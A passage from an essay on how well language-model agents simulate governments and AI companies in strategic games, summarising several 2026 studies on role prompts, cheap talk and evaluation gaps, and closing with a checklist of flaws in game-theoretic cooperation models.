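Language models can play the same roles thousands of times at little cost, so they are tempting substitutes. The online post *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a simulated race among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each played by its own model and subject to American or Chinese jurisdiction. Dozens of runs covered three simulated years. Runs in which the companies could exchange messages scored higher for general prosperity, but a panel of language models awarded those scores. The weights in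 the scoring formula strongly affected the players' behaviour, and DeepSeek kept acting against the values the designers had assigned to it. The simulation did not include the EU. The designers call for more runs before anyone draws firm conclusions.

Controlled experiments suggest that such results depend more on the prompt than on incentives. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, polluting was the stable outcome. Models given a description of their role almost never reached it, even when they could see every payoff. With the payoffs shown and no role descriptions, two of the four models reached it 65% to 90% of the time. A model told to play China may likewise behave as China is commonly portrayed, whatever payoffs the analyst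 enters.

Small models can also be erratic. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four of them in repeated games that included the prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, the models changed their action in 63.8% of rounds, often by simply alternating. With non-binding messages, they did so in 18.9%. This is weak evidence that a hotline calms rivals, because the messages partly worked by reducing erratic switching, and governments do not normally reverse their policy every round.

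Larger models may follow payoffs more consistently, but a player that follows them perfectly only repeats the algebra, and if it departs from them, nobody knows whether a government would do the same. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain that this is hard to check because governments hide or misstate what they want and pursue several aims at once, and there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. They searched nearly 80,000 papers and found only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy. For now, language models are more useful for finding loopholes in a draft agreement or listing likely objections than for estimating whether a government would sign.

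### Signs of a bad model

Several faults are visible without redoing the mathematics:

- It gives one probability for "AI cooperation" and does not say which agreement it means, or whether it means signing, ratifying or complying.
- Every party has the same outside option, although an American exit would restart the race and a European one would not.
- Someone has entered a lead in months as Δ.
- It counts China's victory as a total loss for the United States and then subtracts relative gains as well, so the same fear appears twice.
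- A penalty works only because the model leaves out what it costs the party that imposes it.
- The author chose C after seeing which value produced a pause.
- The answer changes when C moves from 1.7 to 1.8, but the author reports a single result with no range.
- It predicts acceptance of every agreement in the historical record, including those that governments refused.
- No observation in the next year could show that it was wrong.
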